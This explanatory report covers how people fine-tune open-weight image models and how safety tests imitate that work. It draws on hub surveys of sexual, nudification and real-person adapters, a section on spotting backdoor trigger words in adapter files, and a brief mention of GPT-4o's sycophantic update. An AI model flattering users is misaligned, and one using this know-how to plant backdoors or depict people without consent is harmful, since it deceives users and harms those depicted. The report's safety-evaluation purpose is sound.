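# What Open-Weight Image Model Communities Fine-Tune, and What It Means for Safety Tests

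## How people customise an open image model, and what a fine-tuning test imitates

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, was the first large open-weight image model to gain a wide following, and its successors include the FLUX models from Black Forest Labs. Hobbyists, artists and businesses fine-tune these models, which means training them further on their own pictures, to get a particular character, face or style. Many share the results online. Safety researchers fine-tune the same models to find out whether the models' protections still work after users modify them.

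### From noise to a picture

Most open image models are diffusion models. During training, the developer's software takes a captioned picture, adds random noise to it, and has a neural network estimate the noise. The software then adjusts the network's weights slightly to improve the estimate, and repeats this over a very large collection of pictures. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate which part is noise, and removes some of that part. After a few dozen rounds, a picture is left.

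Doing this on every pixel is slow and takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved the work into a compressed space. An encoder shrinks the picture to a small grid of numbers (the latent), all the noising and denoising happens on that grid, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into a picture in one pass. Training minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖², where z_t is the latent with noise at level t, ε is the noise that the software added, c is the encoded caption, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of that noise.

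The prompt enters through c. A text encoder splits the prompt into words and word fragments, looks up a list of numbers (an embedding) for each, and processes these into a form that the image network can use. The network uses them in its cross-attention layers, where each region of the emerging picture draws information from the parts of the prompt that match it best. Each of these layers has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output, and much customisation consists of small changes to them. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a different network design from the early ones, but the process is broadly the same.

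To keep a model from drawing certain things, developers can filter the training pictures, alter the trained weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen kind of content (concept erasure, or unlearning), or attach a separate filter that checks the prompt or the finished picture. The separate filter offers little protection once the weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs the model can trivially disable it. Users can also retrain the weights, and the developer can neither recall the copies nor watch what people do with them. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, OpenAI went back to the previous version, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do for copies people already have. Any lasting protection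 therefore has to be in the weights, and the developer has to guess in advance what users will do to them.

### Ways of changing the model

The most direct way to customise an open image model is full fine-tuning, which continues training all the weights on new pictures and captions. This produces a new checkpoint, a complete set of weights that can generate images by itself. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 Klein Training*, a current user guide, gives a training time of days to weeks and recommends high-end hardware.

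DreamBooth needs far less data. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, wanted a model to learn from only three to five photographs how to draw one specific dog or backpack in new settings. They gave every photograph the same caption, of the form "a [identifier] [class noun]". The class noun ("dog") lets the model use what it already knows about dogs. The identifier is a rare token with almost no prior meaning for the model, so training can tie it to this one animal. Ordinary words work worse because the model first has to unlearn their meaning, and long random strings tend to break up into single letters, which have meanings of their own. Short strings such as "sks" became common choices. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, list "sks" among the known trigger tokens.

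Training on a handful of photographs makes the model start to forget other dogs, and its pictures drift towards the poses in the photographs. Ruiz and colleagues countered this with regularisation images, which are about 1,000 pictures of "a dog" that the original model generates before training. A second term in the training loss rewards the model for still reproducing them. With that term, about 1,000 training steps were enough, or five minutes for Stable Diffusion on one data-centre graphics card. The regularisation images are optional, and leaving them out produces a model that has moved further from the original in unintended ways, which could matter for a safety test.

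Textual inversion does not change the model's weights. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) also start from three to five images, but they search only for a new embedding, in effect a new word, that makes the model reproduce those images. The resulting file is a few kilobytes. The new word can only prompt the model to draw what it already could. When Ruiz and colleagues had people compare results on Stable Diffusion, 68% preferred DreamBooth for likeness to the subject and 22% preferred textual inversion.

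The commonest method today is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, on the hypothesis that the change a model needs in order to learn a new task is much simpler than the model itself. The original weight matrix W stays fixed. Training produces two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is the rank. A 1280 by 1280 matrix has 1,638,400 entries. At rank 16, B and A each have 1280 × 16 = 20,480 entries, so the LoRA trains 40,960 numbers, or 2.5% of the original. At rank 4 the share is about 0.6%, and at rank 128 it is 20%. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as before.

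The rank limits how complex the change can be, because BA can push the layer's output in at most r independent directions. The change in those directions can be any size. Even a rank-4 LoRA can shift a model a long way, so a low rank is not evidence that the modification is mild.

A LoRA is a kind of adapter, a small file that changes a checkpoint's behaviour but cannot generate images on its own. Black Forest Labs says a LoRA is typically 10 to 200 megabytes and takes one to three hours to train on a consumer graphics card. A DreamBooth checkpoint is usually a few gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *Load adapters*.

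These categories overlap. DreamBooth specifies how to arrange the training data and the loss, and LoRA specifies how to store the change, so a user can run DreamBooth training and save the result as a LoRA. According to an older Hugging Face documentation page, community LoRAs "are almost always obtained with DreamBooth". The page gives no count, and "DreamBooth" there may mean any run that ties a trigger word to a small set of pictures, with or without regularisation images.

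Merging needs no training. A user combines the weights of two or more checkpoints of the same design, for instance by averaging them, or permanently adds a LoRA's BA to a checkpoint and saves the sum. Hugging Face's *Merge LoRAs* describes how to do this, and notes that once several LoRAs have been merged into one checkpoint, the software can no longer remove them, so the user has to reload the original model. Because a merge has no training set of its own, a tester cannot imitate one by picking a dataset.

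### The settings of a training run

A few settings describe most fine-tuning runs, and the same settings come up whenever anyone compares real adapters with simulated ones. The examples below come from the guides above, the sample script in Hugging Face's *LoRA*, and *dutchbaroqueflux-klein*, a harmless adapter for Dutch Baroque painting that its uploader, ms2stationthis, documents in some detail.

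| Setting | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Pictures in the training set | 3–5 (Ruiz and colleagues) |
| Captions | The text that goes with each training picture; the user writes it, or a program called an auto-tagger does | Describe everything visible except the thing to be learned (Black Forest Labs) |
| Trigger word | The word in a prompt that calls up what the adapter learned | "dutchbaroque" (ms2stationthis) |
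| Rank | Inner dimension of B and A | 32 (ms2stationthis) |
| Learning rate | Size of each adjustment to the weights | 0.00008–0.0001 for a LoRA, 0.00001–0.00005 for full fine-tuning (Black Forest Labs) |
| Steps | Number of adjustments | 1,500–2,500 for a style (Black Forest Labs); 4,000 (ms2stationthis) |
| Modules trained | Which of the model's matrices receive a B and an A | The four attention matrices (Hugging Face) |
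| Strength | Multiplier on the adapter at generation; 0 switches it off, 1 applies it in full | 0.8–1.0 (ms2stationthis) |

The advice on captions seems backwards at first because the trigger word picks up what the captions leave out. If every caption mentions the red coat, training ties the coat to the words "red coat". Anything the captions don't mention, such as the face or the brushwork, can attach only to the trigger word. Two people with identical pictures can therefore end up with different adapters if they write different captions.

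None of these numbers means much alone. At one picture per step, a thousand steps show the model each photograph in a set of four 250 times, but most pictures in a set of 800 only once. Doubling the learning rate can have some of the same effect as doubling the steps. The Baroque adapter ran for 4,000 steps, although the developer's guide suggests at most 2,500 for a style. One adapter is little evidence, but it illustrates why official recommendations are a poor substitute for records of what users did.

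### Hubs, and adapters on top of adapters

People find and share these files on model hubs. Hugging Face hosts AI models of all kinds and maintains Diffusers, a widely used software library for running and training image models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) describes Civitai as a community platform for image generation, with social features that encourage people to personalise models and post the pictures they make. Nearly all the model files there are adapters rather than checkpoints.

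A user typically downloads a checkpoint, which may already be somebody's fine-tune or merge, and loads one or more compatible adapters onto it. With two LoRAs at strengths s₁ and s₂, a weight matrix becomes

W' = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

where W belongs to the chosen checkpoint. One adapter might supply a character and the other a drawing style, each with its own trigger word in the prompt. So the model that produces the final picture is often an assembly. Nobody trained it as a whole, and it may exist only on one person's computer for an afternoon.

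### What a fine-tuning test does

A fine-tuning safety test compresses all of this into an experiment. The tester takes a model with some protection, generates images from a fixed set of prompts that ask for the unwanted content, and counts how many images show it. Then the tester fine-tunes the model as a user might, runs the same prompts again, and compares. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, a benchmark for image models, write the comparison as

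Δ = h(after fine-tuning) − h(before fine-tuning)

where h is a harmfulness score on the prompt set. Automatic classifiers usually do the counting, and they make mistakes. When Alam and colleagues checked theirs against human judgement on 250 images, it flagged about one safe image in ten and missed about one unsafe image in nine. A large Δ easily survives errors of that size. A difference of a few points may not.

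Setting up a fine-tuning test is harder than measuring its results. The tester has to choose the starting model, the training pictures, the captions, the method and every setting in the table, and each choice is an assumption about users. Whether a choice is good depends on what the test is for.

One aim of a fine-tuning test is to estimate what typically happens. Alam and colleagues describe an "unintentional attacker", a person or company that fine-tunes a protected model on harmless pictures without knowing what the developer removed, and accidentally weakens the protection. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, are concerned about the same kind of user, and found that suppressed nudity can return after training on pictures of Pokémon. Fine-tuning on harmless data for a harmless purpose is called benign fine-tuning.

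The other aim is to bound the worst case. Before OpenAI released its open-weight language model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as they could make it at biological threats and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They compared the result with other models, and the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. This is called malicious fine-tuning, and because it tests the worst case, it doesn't matter whether most users would attempt it.

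The two aims correspond to different quantities. Typical harm is the average of h over the modifications people make, weighted by how common each one is. Worst-case harm is the maximum of h over everything a determined user could manage. To estimate the average, a tester needs to know the population of real modifications and decide what "common" means, since counting uploads, downloads or finished pictures can give different results. To estimate the maximum, the tester needs a realistic limit on the attacker's skill, data and money. Without one, the result is known in advance, because Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at most hope to make this onerous. A worst-case test also finds only the worst harm the testers managed to produce, so the true maximum is higher if they tried less hard than real users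 do or tried the wrong things.

The law also limits how image models can be tested. Testers generally cannot train a model to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to see how well it works, so Africa and colleagues studied harmless stand-ins. Evidence about the worst case for one of the gravest harms therefore has to come from sources other than direct tests.

Whether typical fine-tuning is benign is an empirical question, though many test designs assume that it is. If a large share of real adapters exist to produce sexual images, a test on cartoon animals may be accurate for an innocent user but not for the average one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for developers to consider a whole distribution of downstream variants and also to evaluate the worst case under adversarial fine-tuning. The first is hard to do without some idea of what the distribution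 looks like.

Some conclusions about safeguards don't depend on knowing how people actually fine-tune image models. Kim and colleagues' Pokémon run shows that harmless training can weaken a safeguard, and it would show this even if nobody else had ever trained on Pokémon. Claims about how often safeguards fail in real use, or which safeguard holds up best there, depend much more on that knowledge. We therefore need to find out what people fine-tune open image models to do, and where the simulated versions differ enough to change a test's conclusions.

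## Model hub records: what gets uploaded and downloaded

Every model on a hub has a page with a title, a description, tags, the base model it works with and a download count. The hubs also provide this information through APIs, so researchers can collect it for hundreds of thousands of models without generating any images. These records cover more models than any other evidence of what people fine-tune image models for. However, most of the information comes from uploaders, who write the titles, choose the tags and want other people to find their models.

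### Civitai in January 2025

Wagner and Cetinic's study of Civitai is the closest thing to a census, covering the site from its opening in November 2022 to 19 January 2025. Of the 232,164 assets they counted, 94% were adapters and 4.3% were checkpoints. The rest were accessories such as prompt templates and pose guides. (Elsewhere the paper gives slightly inconsistent totals of 221,304 adapters and 9,948 checkpoints, but the difference is too small to matter here.) The study also covered about 40 million published images and the captions stored inside adapter files, but the model pages alone give a fair idea of the subjects.

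The most common tag is "character", which appears on 112,051 models, about half of the total. Roughly 30% of models are tagged "anime", and about three-quarters of those (53,792) are also tagged "character". Many related tags are names of franchises such as Dragon Ball, One Piece and Gundam. Another large group describes visual styles such as oil painting, watercolour and photorealism. The tag "woman" appears on 29.2% of models, "girls" on 15.7% and "female" on 11.2%. These percentages can't be added together because one model can have all three tags.

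Uploaders use tags partly to advertise their models. One of the most downloaded adapters imitates painting styles and has no particular connection to women, yet its uploader tagged it "female". Wagner and Cetinic suspect that the uploader wanted it to appear in more searches. The true share of models made to depict women could therefore be somewhat lower than the tags suggest, but nobody has measured the difference.

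Civitai's metadata also includes a "person of interest" flag for models designed to imitate a real individual. Of the 221,304 adapters, 33,804 (15.27%) had this flag. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (October 2026) still cites this figure as its evidence of how common such adapters are. Civitai banned real-person models in 2025, so the same count on that site today would be very different.

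### The 30 most downloaded adapters

Wagner and Cetinic also list the 30 most downloaded adapters with their tags. The table below groups these adapters by name and tag, though a few could reasonably go in another row.

| What the adapter is for | Adapters | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common flaws (negative embeddings) | 10 | 2.9 million |
| Adjusting detail, contrast or apparent age | 5 | 1.6 million |
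| Sexual anatomy, poses, undressing and pornographic styles | 6 | 1.3 million |
| Other drawing and rendering styles | 5 | 1.2 million |
| Generic faces and hairstyles | 4 | 0.8 million |

A negative embedding is a textual inversion file that the user puts in the negative prompt, a second text field for what the picture should not contain. Its maker has typically trained it on bad pictures, such as ones with malformed hands, and the program then steers away from pictures like them. EasyNegative, the most downloaded adapter with 594,253 downloads, is a negative embedding. All ten of these files, a third of the list, leave the model's weights unchanged.

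None of the 30 is named after a real person, and none is for a single fictional character, even though character models make up about half of everything on the site. People want to draw tens of thousands of different characters, but most users care about only a few of them, whereas almost anyone can use a tool that fixes hands. A top-30 list favors models with the broadest appeal, so it is a poor guide to what most people train.

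The sexual adapters in the list have broad appeal for the same reason. They supply anatomy or a pose that a user can combine with any character or person. The most popular of them had 363,060 downloads, and its name refers directly to "nudification", the practice of altering a photograph of a clothed person to make them appear naked.

Checkpoints get even more downloads, since every picture needs one. The most downloaded asset on Civitai at the time, a photorealistic checkpoint called Realistic Vision, had over 1.5 million. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most popular checkpoints with "woman" and "man". Most of the women in the resulting images were nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The researchers found a weaker form of the same bias in the original Stable Diffusion models. A nonsexual adapter can therefore be used with a checkpoint that produces nudity unprompted.

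### Models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied models of real people. It covered every model on Civitai tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. There were 34,439 of these models, 80% of them LoRAs, and they had 14.9 million downloads in total.

That total is very close to the 33,804 adapters with the person-of-interest flag, although the two studies used different markers. About 15% of the models on Civitai in late 2024 therefore probably depicted real people, but both markers may have missed some. *What Lurks Within?* (2025), which used real-person LoRAs from Civitai to test an auditing method, searched for "actress", "actor" and "real_person" as well as "celebrity". And someone who trains an adapter on a classmate or a former partner has no reason to call it a celebrity model, or to upload it at all.

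"Celebrity" is a broad category in these records. Hawkins and colleagues found 1,165 models tagged for Instagram, 504 for YouTube, 317 for Twitch and 287 for TikTok, and at least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models, 97 depict women. Forty-six of the 100 depict people from film and television, 25 depict musicians, 14 depict adult film performers and 13 depict internet personalities.

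It is hard to tell from the tags how many of these models are for making sexual images. "Sexy" appears on 14.5% of them and "pornstar" on nearly 9%, but "nude" and "nsfw" appear on only 0.2% and 0.1%. At the time, Civitai prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people on the site but allowed models that could produce them, so uploaders had good reason to leave out explicit words. Some still stated in their descriptions that the training set had contained explicit images.

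For ethical reasons, the authors did not generate any images themselves, so their only evidence of the models' purpose is what uploaders wrote in the descriptions. Many uploaders mention training on as few as 20 pictures of the person, and the makers of some of the most popular models used around 200.

A small number of people made most of the celebrity models. Of the 2,804 uploaders, 1,397 had made just one model each, which together account for 4% of the models. The rest averaged more than 23 each, and a single user had made 975. If the prolific uploaders reuse the same settings for different celebrities, which seems likely, then a few people's habits determine the technical characteristics of a typical real-person adapter. Tips on the site don't explain their productivity, since all the celebrity models together had received about $1,500 worth of Civitai's internal currency, or some four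 cents per model.

### Why the shares differ so much

For the second part of their study, Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face. They searched for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name and dropped any with fewer than 250 downloads on Civitai or fewer than 10 a month on Hugging Face. On Civitai they kept only LoRAs. They counted a model as depicting a real person if its title or description pointed to someone identifiable, including an actor referred to by a photorealistic role. They looked names up where necessary. By this standard, 2,081 models depict real people, and 96% of those depict women.

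They counted a model as sexual if its title contained one of a few words such as "nsfw" or "porn", or if the model depicted an adult film performer. This test is narrow, so the sexual shares below are best read as minimums. A model can be in both categories.

| Models | Real-person: share of models | Real-person: share of downloads | Sexual: share of models | Sexual: share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
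| Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face (3,872) | 0.28% | 0.05% | 4.6% | 9.3% |
| Stable Diffusion on Civitai (7,119) | 11% | 8.5% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| FLUX on Hugging Face (1,286) | 14.5% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| FLUX on Civitai (3,072) | 35% | 21% | 5.3% | 12% |

The share of fine-tunes that depict real people varies so widely across this table that one could quote almost any number for it. Some of this variation reflects real differences between the sites. Hugging Face prohibits content that depicts people without their consent, while Civitai had no such rule for models at the time. The two sites also serve different users. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than two million public models, and much of what people upload there has little to do with the hobby that Civitai was built for.

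The hub can't be the whole explanation, because the real-person share also varies widely by base model within each hub. On Hugging Face it is about 50 times higher for FLUX than for Stable Diffusion, and on Civitai it is three times higher. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the difference to FLUX's better image quality and the ease of training LoRAs for it. They also found that uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX came out. But part of the difference is probably due to when the models were uploaded. The FLUX models all date from the last five months of 2024, when people were uploading more celebrity models than ever (almost 2,400 in December alone), while the Stable Diffusion models had been accumulating since 2022.

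The rest of the variation comes from how the researchers built the sample. Keeping only LoRAs on Civitai raises the real-person share there, since people rarely make a whole checkpoint to depict one individual. Searching by the base model's name is a bigger problem. It found 7,119 Stable Diffusion LoRAs on a site with over 200,000 adapters, so it must have missed most of those made for Stable Diffusion and its descendants. This would also raise the real-person share, because anyone who offers adapters of the same actress for several base models has to show which base model each one is for, while the maker of an anime adapter may not bother. The download threshold also removes many models. The labelled set includes only 1,884 real-person models from Civitai, while 34,439 models had the celebrity tag.

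These choices matter most for the finding by Hawkins and colleagues that 44.3% of the FLUX LoRAs uploaded to Civitai in December 2024 depicted real people, after a steady rise since August. If the same download threshold applied, a December upload needed 250 downloads within a few weeks to be counted. The figure would then cover only new FLUX LoRAs that became popular quickly, which could depict real people more or less often than the rest. It is still strong evidence that depicting real people had become one of the main uses of FLUX on Civitai. For the share of all image fine-tunes that depict real people, 15% is the better estimate, though it too covers only one site before the ban.

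### Uploads and downloads rank uses differently

Hugging Face has about four times as many FLUX models of real people (186) as sexual ones (44), but the sexual models get almost four times as many downloads a month (291,279 versus 75,632). On Civitai, the same category leads in both uploads and downloads, but the average sexual FLUX model still has about four times as many downloads as the average real-person one.

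The same pattern holds for Civitai as a whole. Civitai's *2024 Transparency Report* lists 291.4 million downloads for that year, while celebrity models had 14.9 million in total since the site began. Assuming both sources count downloads the same way, celebrity models had at most about 5% of all downloads, even though they made up about 15% of models. The average celebrity model had 433 downloads. The 100 most popular averaged over 14,000 each, less than a tenth of the downloads for the site's thirtieth most popular adapter.

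There are very many real-person models, but most have few users. Their low download counts are not very reassuring, because an adapter of one particular woman can do serious harm with a single download, whereas a general sexual adapter needs thousands of users before it does much harm.

Safety tests meant to imitate the training runs people carry out should be based on uploads, which are mostly of characters, with a large minority of real people. If the aim is to test the modified models people go on to use, the sample should be weighted by downloads, which gives a much larger share to quality fixes, popular checkpoints and general sexual content.

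Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. Civitai's users created 599.6 million images and videos on the site itself in 2024, and the site can apply an adapter without the user downloading the file. A file downloaded once might produce ten thousand pictures or none.

### A newer survey, of eight hubs

The most recent large count is in *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) and runs to 31 May 2026. They searched eight hubs using 99 keywords based on their list of uses that at least one of seven major hubs prohibits or restricts. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge from each model's page what the model was advertised for. This identified 23,947 models, including 10,678 on Civitai, 8,318 on an archive site that lists models from other hubs, and 621 on Hugging Face.

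About 76% of the models are for sexual content and 38% are for material that infringes intellectual property; many are for both. Violence, gore and horror account for 4%. The classifier put 1,105 models (almost 5%) in a category for minors in sexual contexts. One model had more than 19 million downloads, and 12 had over a million.

These percentages can't be compared with Wagner and Cetinic's, because Wang and colleagues searched for restricted uses and so mostly found models for those uses. They don't report what share of all models on any hub are for such uses. "Restricted" is also a broad category. The largest group by far, with 17,499 models, is for sexualised poses, camera angles and props, which several of the hubs allow. Wang and colleagues also count each version of a model and each copy on another hub separately. About 41% of the models had such copies, so the number of distinct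 models must be quite a bit smaller than 23,947.

The survey includes only 935 models of real people, while Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 on one site 17 months earlier. Civitai's ban surely accounts for much of the difference, but the survey's method would have produced a low number anyway. Its ten keywords, taken from the hubs' policies, will miss many pages whose title is just a person's name. Until someone repeats the earlier count by the same method, there is no good estimate of how many real-person models remain on the hubs.

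### Adapters that nobody publishes

Hub surveys can only include what people upload. Civitai also lets users train LoRAs on its own servers, and the number trained there is the best available indication of how much fine-tuning stays private. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites 446,000 LoRAs for 2024, based on Civitai's transparency report, which gives 445,600 "trained on-site". (The paper also cites 600 million images and videos "downloaded", but in Civitai's report these are the ones created on the site.) Civitai earned about $300,600 from training that year, or about 67 cents per LoRA, which is cheap enough for people to experiment.

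Wagner and Cetinic found 221,304 adapters on Civitai in January 2025, from all years and including those that people had trained on their own computers. By this count, at least half of the LoRAs trained on the site in 2024 were not public by then. The minimum is lower using Civitai's own figure of 320,300 resources published by users in 2024 alone. If all of those were LoRAs trained on the site that year, 125,300 of the LoRAs trained there, or 28%, would remain unpublished.

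It isn't clear why Civitai counts more uploads in one year than Wagner and Cetinic found in total. Removals by moderators can't explain the gap, since there were only about 4,500 in 2024. Civitai might be counting every new version of a model, or uploaders might have withdrawn a lot of their own work. In any case, the real unpublished share must be well above 28%, because the 320,300 uploads include checkpoints and many adapters trained elsewhere. Most LoRAs trained on Civitai therefore probably stay private, but the published numbers don't quite prove it.

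An article by RunPod, a company that rents out graphics processors, quotes a Civitai engineer as saying that Civitai trained 868,069 LoRAs on RunPod's servers in one month, nearly twice Civitai's total for all of 2024. Rapid growth doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the article's figure for image generation on Civitai, 50 million a month, almost exactly matches the 2024 report. The engineer may have been counting something else, such as intermediate versions saved during training. Until someone explains the difference, Civitai's annual figure is safer to use.

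Some unpublished LoRAs may never be used. A person might train five versions of a character, upload the best and leave the other four unpublished. Other unpublished LoRAs will depict the user's own face, their dog or a product they sell. Some will depict people who never agreed to it, which gives the users who made them good reason to keep them off a public page. Hawkins and colleagues expect the most serious abuse to be among these private adapters, and call their own results "likely just the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, but it concerns the worst cases. It is unknown whether private adapters are more harmful on average than public ones, and they could easily be less harmful if most are failed drafts and family portraits.

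A model's page does not always describe accurately what was uploaded. Africa and colleagues collected the pages and file metadata of 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hub and found detailed training records for fewer than a quarter of them. They point out that a description may be incomplete or deliberately misleading. For example, if the uploader of a LoRA trained on explicit pictures of an adult performer gave only the performer's name, a survey of titles and tags would count it as an ordinary portrait model.

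## Adapter files: the training settings and captions they record

A hub page contains only what the uploader chose to write, but the adapter file often contains more. LoRAs usually come as safetensors files, which begin with a short block of text, the header, followed by the matrices. Many training programs save a record of the run in the header. Depending on the program, it may include the base model, the number of training pictures, the learning rate, the number of steps, and every caption phrase and how often it occurred.

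Wagner and Cetinic reproduce parts of two headers. One, from an adapter for a character in Japanese dress, lists 108 training pictures. The phrases "1girl" and "solo" occur 108 times each, "japanese clothes" 79 times and "sword" 51 times. These counts suggest that every picture shows a lone female figure, about half the time with a sword. The other header is from a run of 3,940 steps with captions in full sentences. The program split these at the commas, so the header lists "adding a pop of color" as a tag.

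A header is plain text that anyone can edit or delete, but the weights are harder to disguise. The shapes of the matrices B and A show the rank, and each pair is labelled with the name of the layer it modifies so that the image program can add the change in the right place. Other training details are much harder to recover. When Africa and colleagues tried to predict the learning rate and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight adjustments) from the main direction of each weight change, they did no better than chance.

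### Ranks and modules in 63,288 adapters

Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute released the largest published survey of adapter files in July 2026, as groundwork for a detector that screens adapters by their weights. The survey covers 63,288 image LoRAs from one large, unnamed hub. They could determine the rank of 91.5% of the files and the trained modules of 92.4%.

| Rank | Share of adapters |
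|---|---|
| 16 | 47.4% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
| 32 | 14.8% |
| 64 | 5.2% |
| 2 or lower | 4.8% |
| 8 | 3.3% |
| 128 | 1.7% |
| Any other rank | 5.3% |

Nearly half the adapters have rank 16, and almost three-quarters have rank 16 or lower.

In 64.2% of the files, the LoRA changes both the attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, and the feed-forward or projection layers, which process the result further. Another 20.5% change only feed-forward or projection layers, and 13.1% change only attention layers. The remaining 2.2% include convolution layers, which work on small areas of the picture.

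*What Lurks Within?* describes LoRA in practice as applied to all the attention modules of a diffusion model. Hugging Face's *(LoRA) Fine-Tuning FLUX.1-dev on Consumer Hardware* likewise trains only the query, key, value and output matrices. Only about one in eight adapters on the surveyed hub fits that description, so a researcher who copies either example is using a minority method.

It isn't clear who makes the 20.5% of adapters that don't train attention layers. The instructions for Ostris's *AI Toolkit*, a popular training program, include a recipe that trains just two projection layers of FLUX at rank 128, but only 1.7% of adapters have that rank, so the recipe as documented can explain very little of the group. Some of the group may be misclassified, because some versions of the FLUX code combine query, key and value into a single projection, which a count based on layer names could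 put in the wrong category.

### One hub at one date

Africa and colleagues took the base model from the uploader's description, which included one for 98.1% of the files. FLUX was by far the most common. The mix of base models is very different in *ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of about 242,000 LoRAs from Civitai and the images people made with them between September 2023 and January 2025.

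| Base model | Unnamed hub (Africa and colleagues) | Civitai (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 68.7% | 9% |
| SDXL and its descendants | 18.5% | 43% (31% Pony, 12% SDXL 1.0) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.0% | 41% |
| Everything else | 8.7% | about 7% |

SDXL is a larger Stable Diffusion model from 2023, and Pony is a community checkpoint built on it. Africa and colleagues count Pony as SDXL, so the table does too.

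Timing partly explains the difference. FLUX existed for only about the last six months of the period Guo and colleagues studied, and the later survey also includes models such as Qwen-Image and Z-Image that came out after that period ended. Filtering doesn't explain the difference. Guo and colleagues filtered out images whose prompts a text classifier scored as probably toxic, which removed 13% of the images but only 771 of the LoRAs.

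But time can't fully explain the difference. By January 2025, Civitai already had roughly 99,000 LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, more than all the adapters in the later survey combined. For new uploads alone to reduce the share of these LoRAs from 41% to 4%, the site would have needed about 2.5 million LoRAs in total, roughly ten times as many as Guo and colleagues found there. So either the unnamed hub is a different site with different users, or the survey covered only an unrepresentative part of Civitai.

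Neither set of percentages is a good estimate for image LoRAs in general. The mix of base models also affects the ranks and modules, because people use different programs and settings for different base models. Africa and colleagues don't break the ranks down by base model, so the 47.4% at rank 16 may mostly describe FLUX adapters. The typical rank of a Pony adapter on Civitai could be different.

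Old base models also stay in use long after uploaders switch to newer ones. As of January 2025, at least 20 of the 30 adapters with the most downloads since Civitai opened were made for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was then more than two years old. Cumulative counts favour older files, but a safeguard test on the newest model alone would still miss much of what people had on their computers.

### What the detailed headers contain

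Of the surveyed adapters, 21% have a header with a full training recipe. Africa and colleagues attribute these to a program they call Software A. Another 45% come from Software B, which saves only the base model, the number of steps or passes through the data, and a single trigger word. The remaining third are a mixture.

Software A is probably sd-scripts, a collection of training scripts by the developer kohya, because its headers contain the kinds of fields that Wagner and Cetinic reproduce. Software B's sparse record fits AI Toolkit, but Africa and colleagues don't confirm either identification.

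They searched the detailed headers for signs of a backdoor, meaning an adapter that seems harmless until the prompt contains a secret word. Training a backdoor, much like DreamBooth, uses an unusual trigger word and, optionally, regularisation images.

| Feature of the training run | Share of 13,224 adapters |
|---|---|
| Trains the text encoder | 49.5% |
| Rare trigger word | 12.4% |
| Rare trigger word on a minority of the pictures | 1.9% |
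| Regularisation images | 1.6% |
| Rare trigger word and regularisation images | 0.2% (22 adapters) |

The last row is the textbook DreamBooth recipe, which combines a rare trigger word with regularisation images. Almost nobody follows it, and only 22 adapters have both. If the two choices were independent, about 26 would, so they don't tend to occur together.

Over 98% of these users train without regularisation images, so their adapters are more likely to change the model in unintended ways. Experiments would have to show whether those changes include weakening a safeguard, but a test that uses regularisation images would match the practice of fewer than 2% of these users.

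Africa and colleagues' 12.4% for rare trigger words counts known tokens such as "sks" and "tok" and mixtures of letters and digits such as "f10wer3". An obscure character's name would presumably not count, although the model may have learned just as little about it.

Text-encoder training matters because the text encoder processes every prompt. A LoRA confined to the image network changes how the model turns the encoded prompt into an image. One that includes the text encoder can also change how the model encodes words, including words unrelated to the adapter's subject. About half of these adapters include text-encoder training, but that figure probably doesn't apply to the rest of the hub. AI Toolkit's example file for FLUX turns text-encoder training off, with a comment that such training probably won't work. If Software B is AI Toolkit and its users leave that setting alone, the share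 across both programs falls to about 16%.

### How many pictures

Detailed headers usually include the number of training pictures, but Africa and colleagues don't report the distribution, so the best evidence is what uploaders write and what guides recommend. Some uploaders' descriptions mention 20 pictures, or around 200 for some of the most popular models. Hawkins and colleagues cite guidance on Civitai that a FLUX LoRA needs only 20 to 30 pictures, and a video tutorial that advertises training in as little as 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Ostris also gives 24 GB as the minimum for training FLUX.1.

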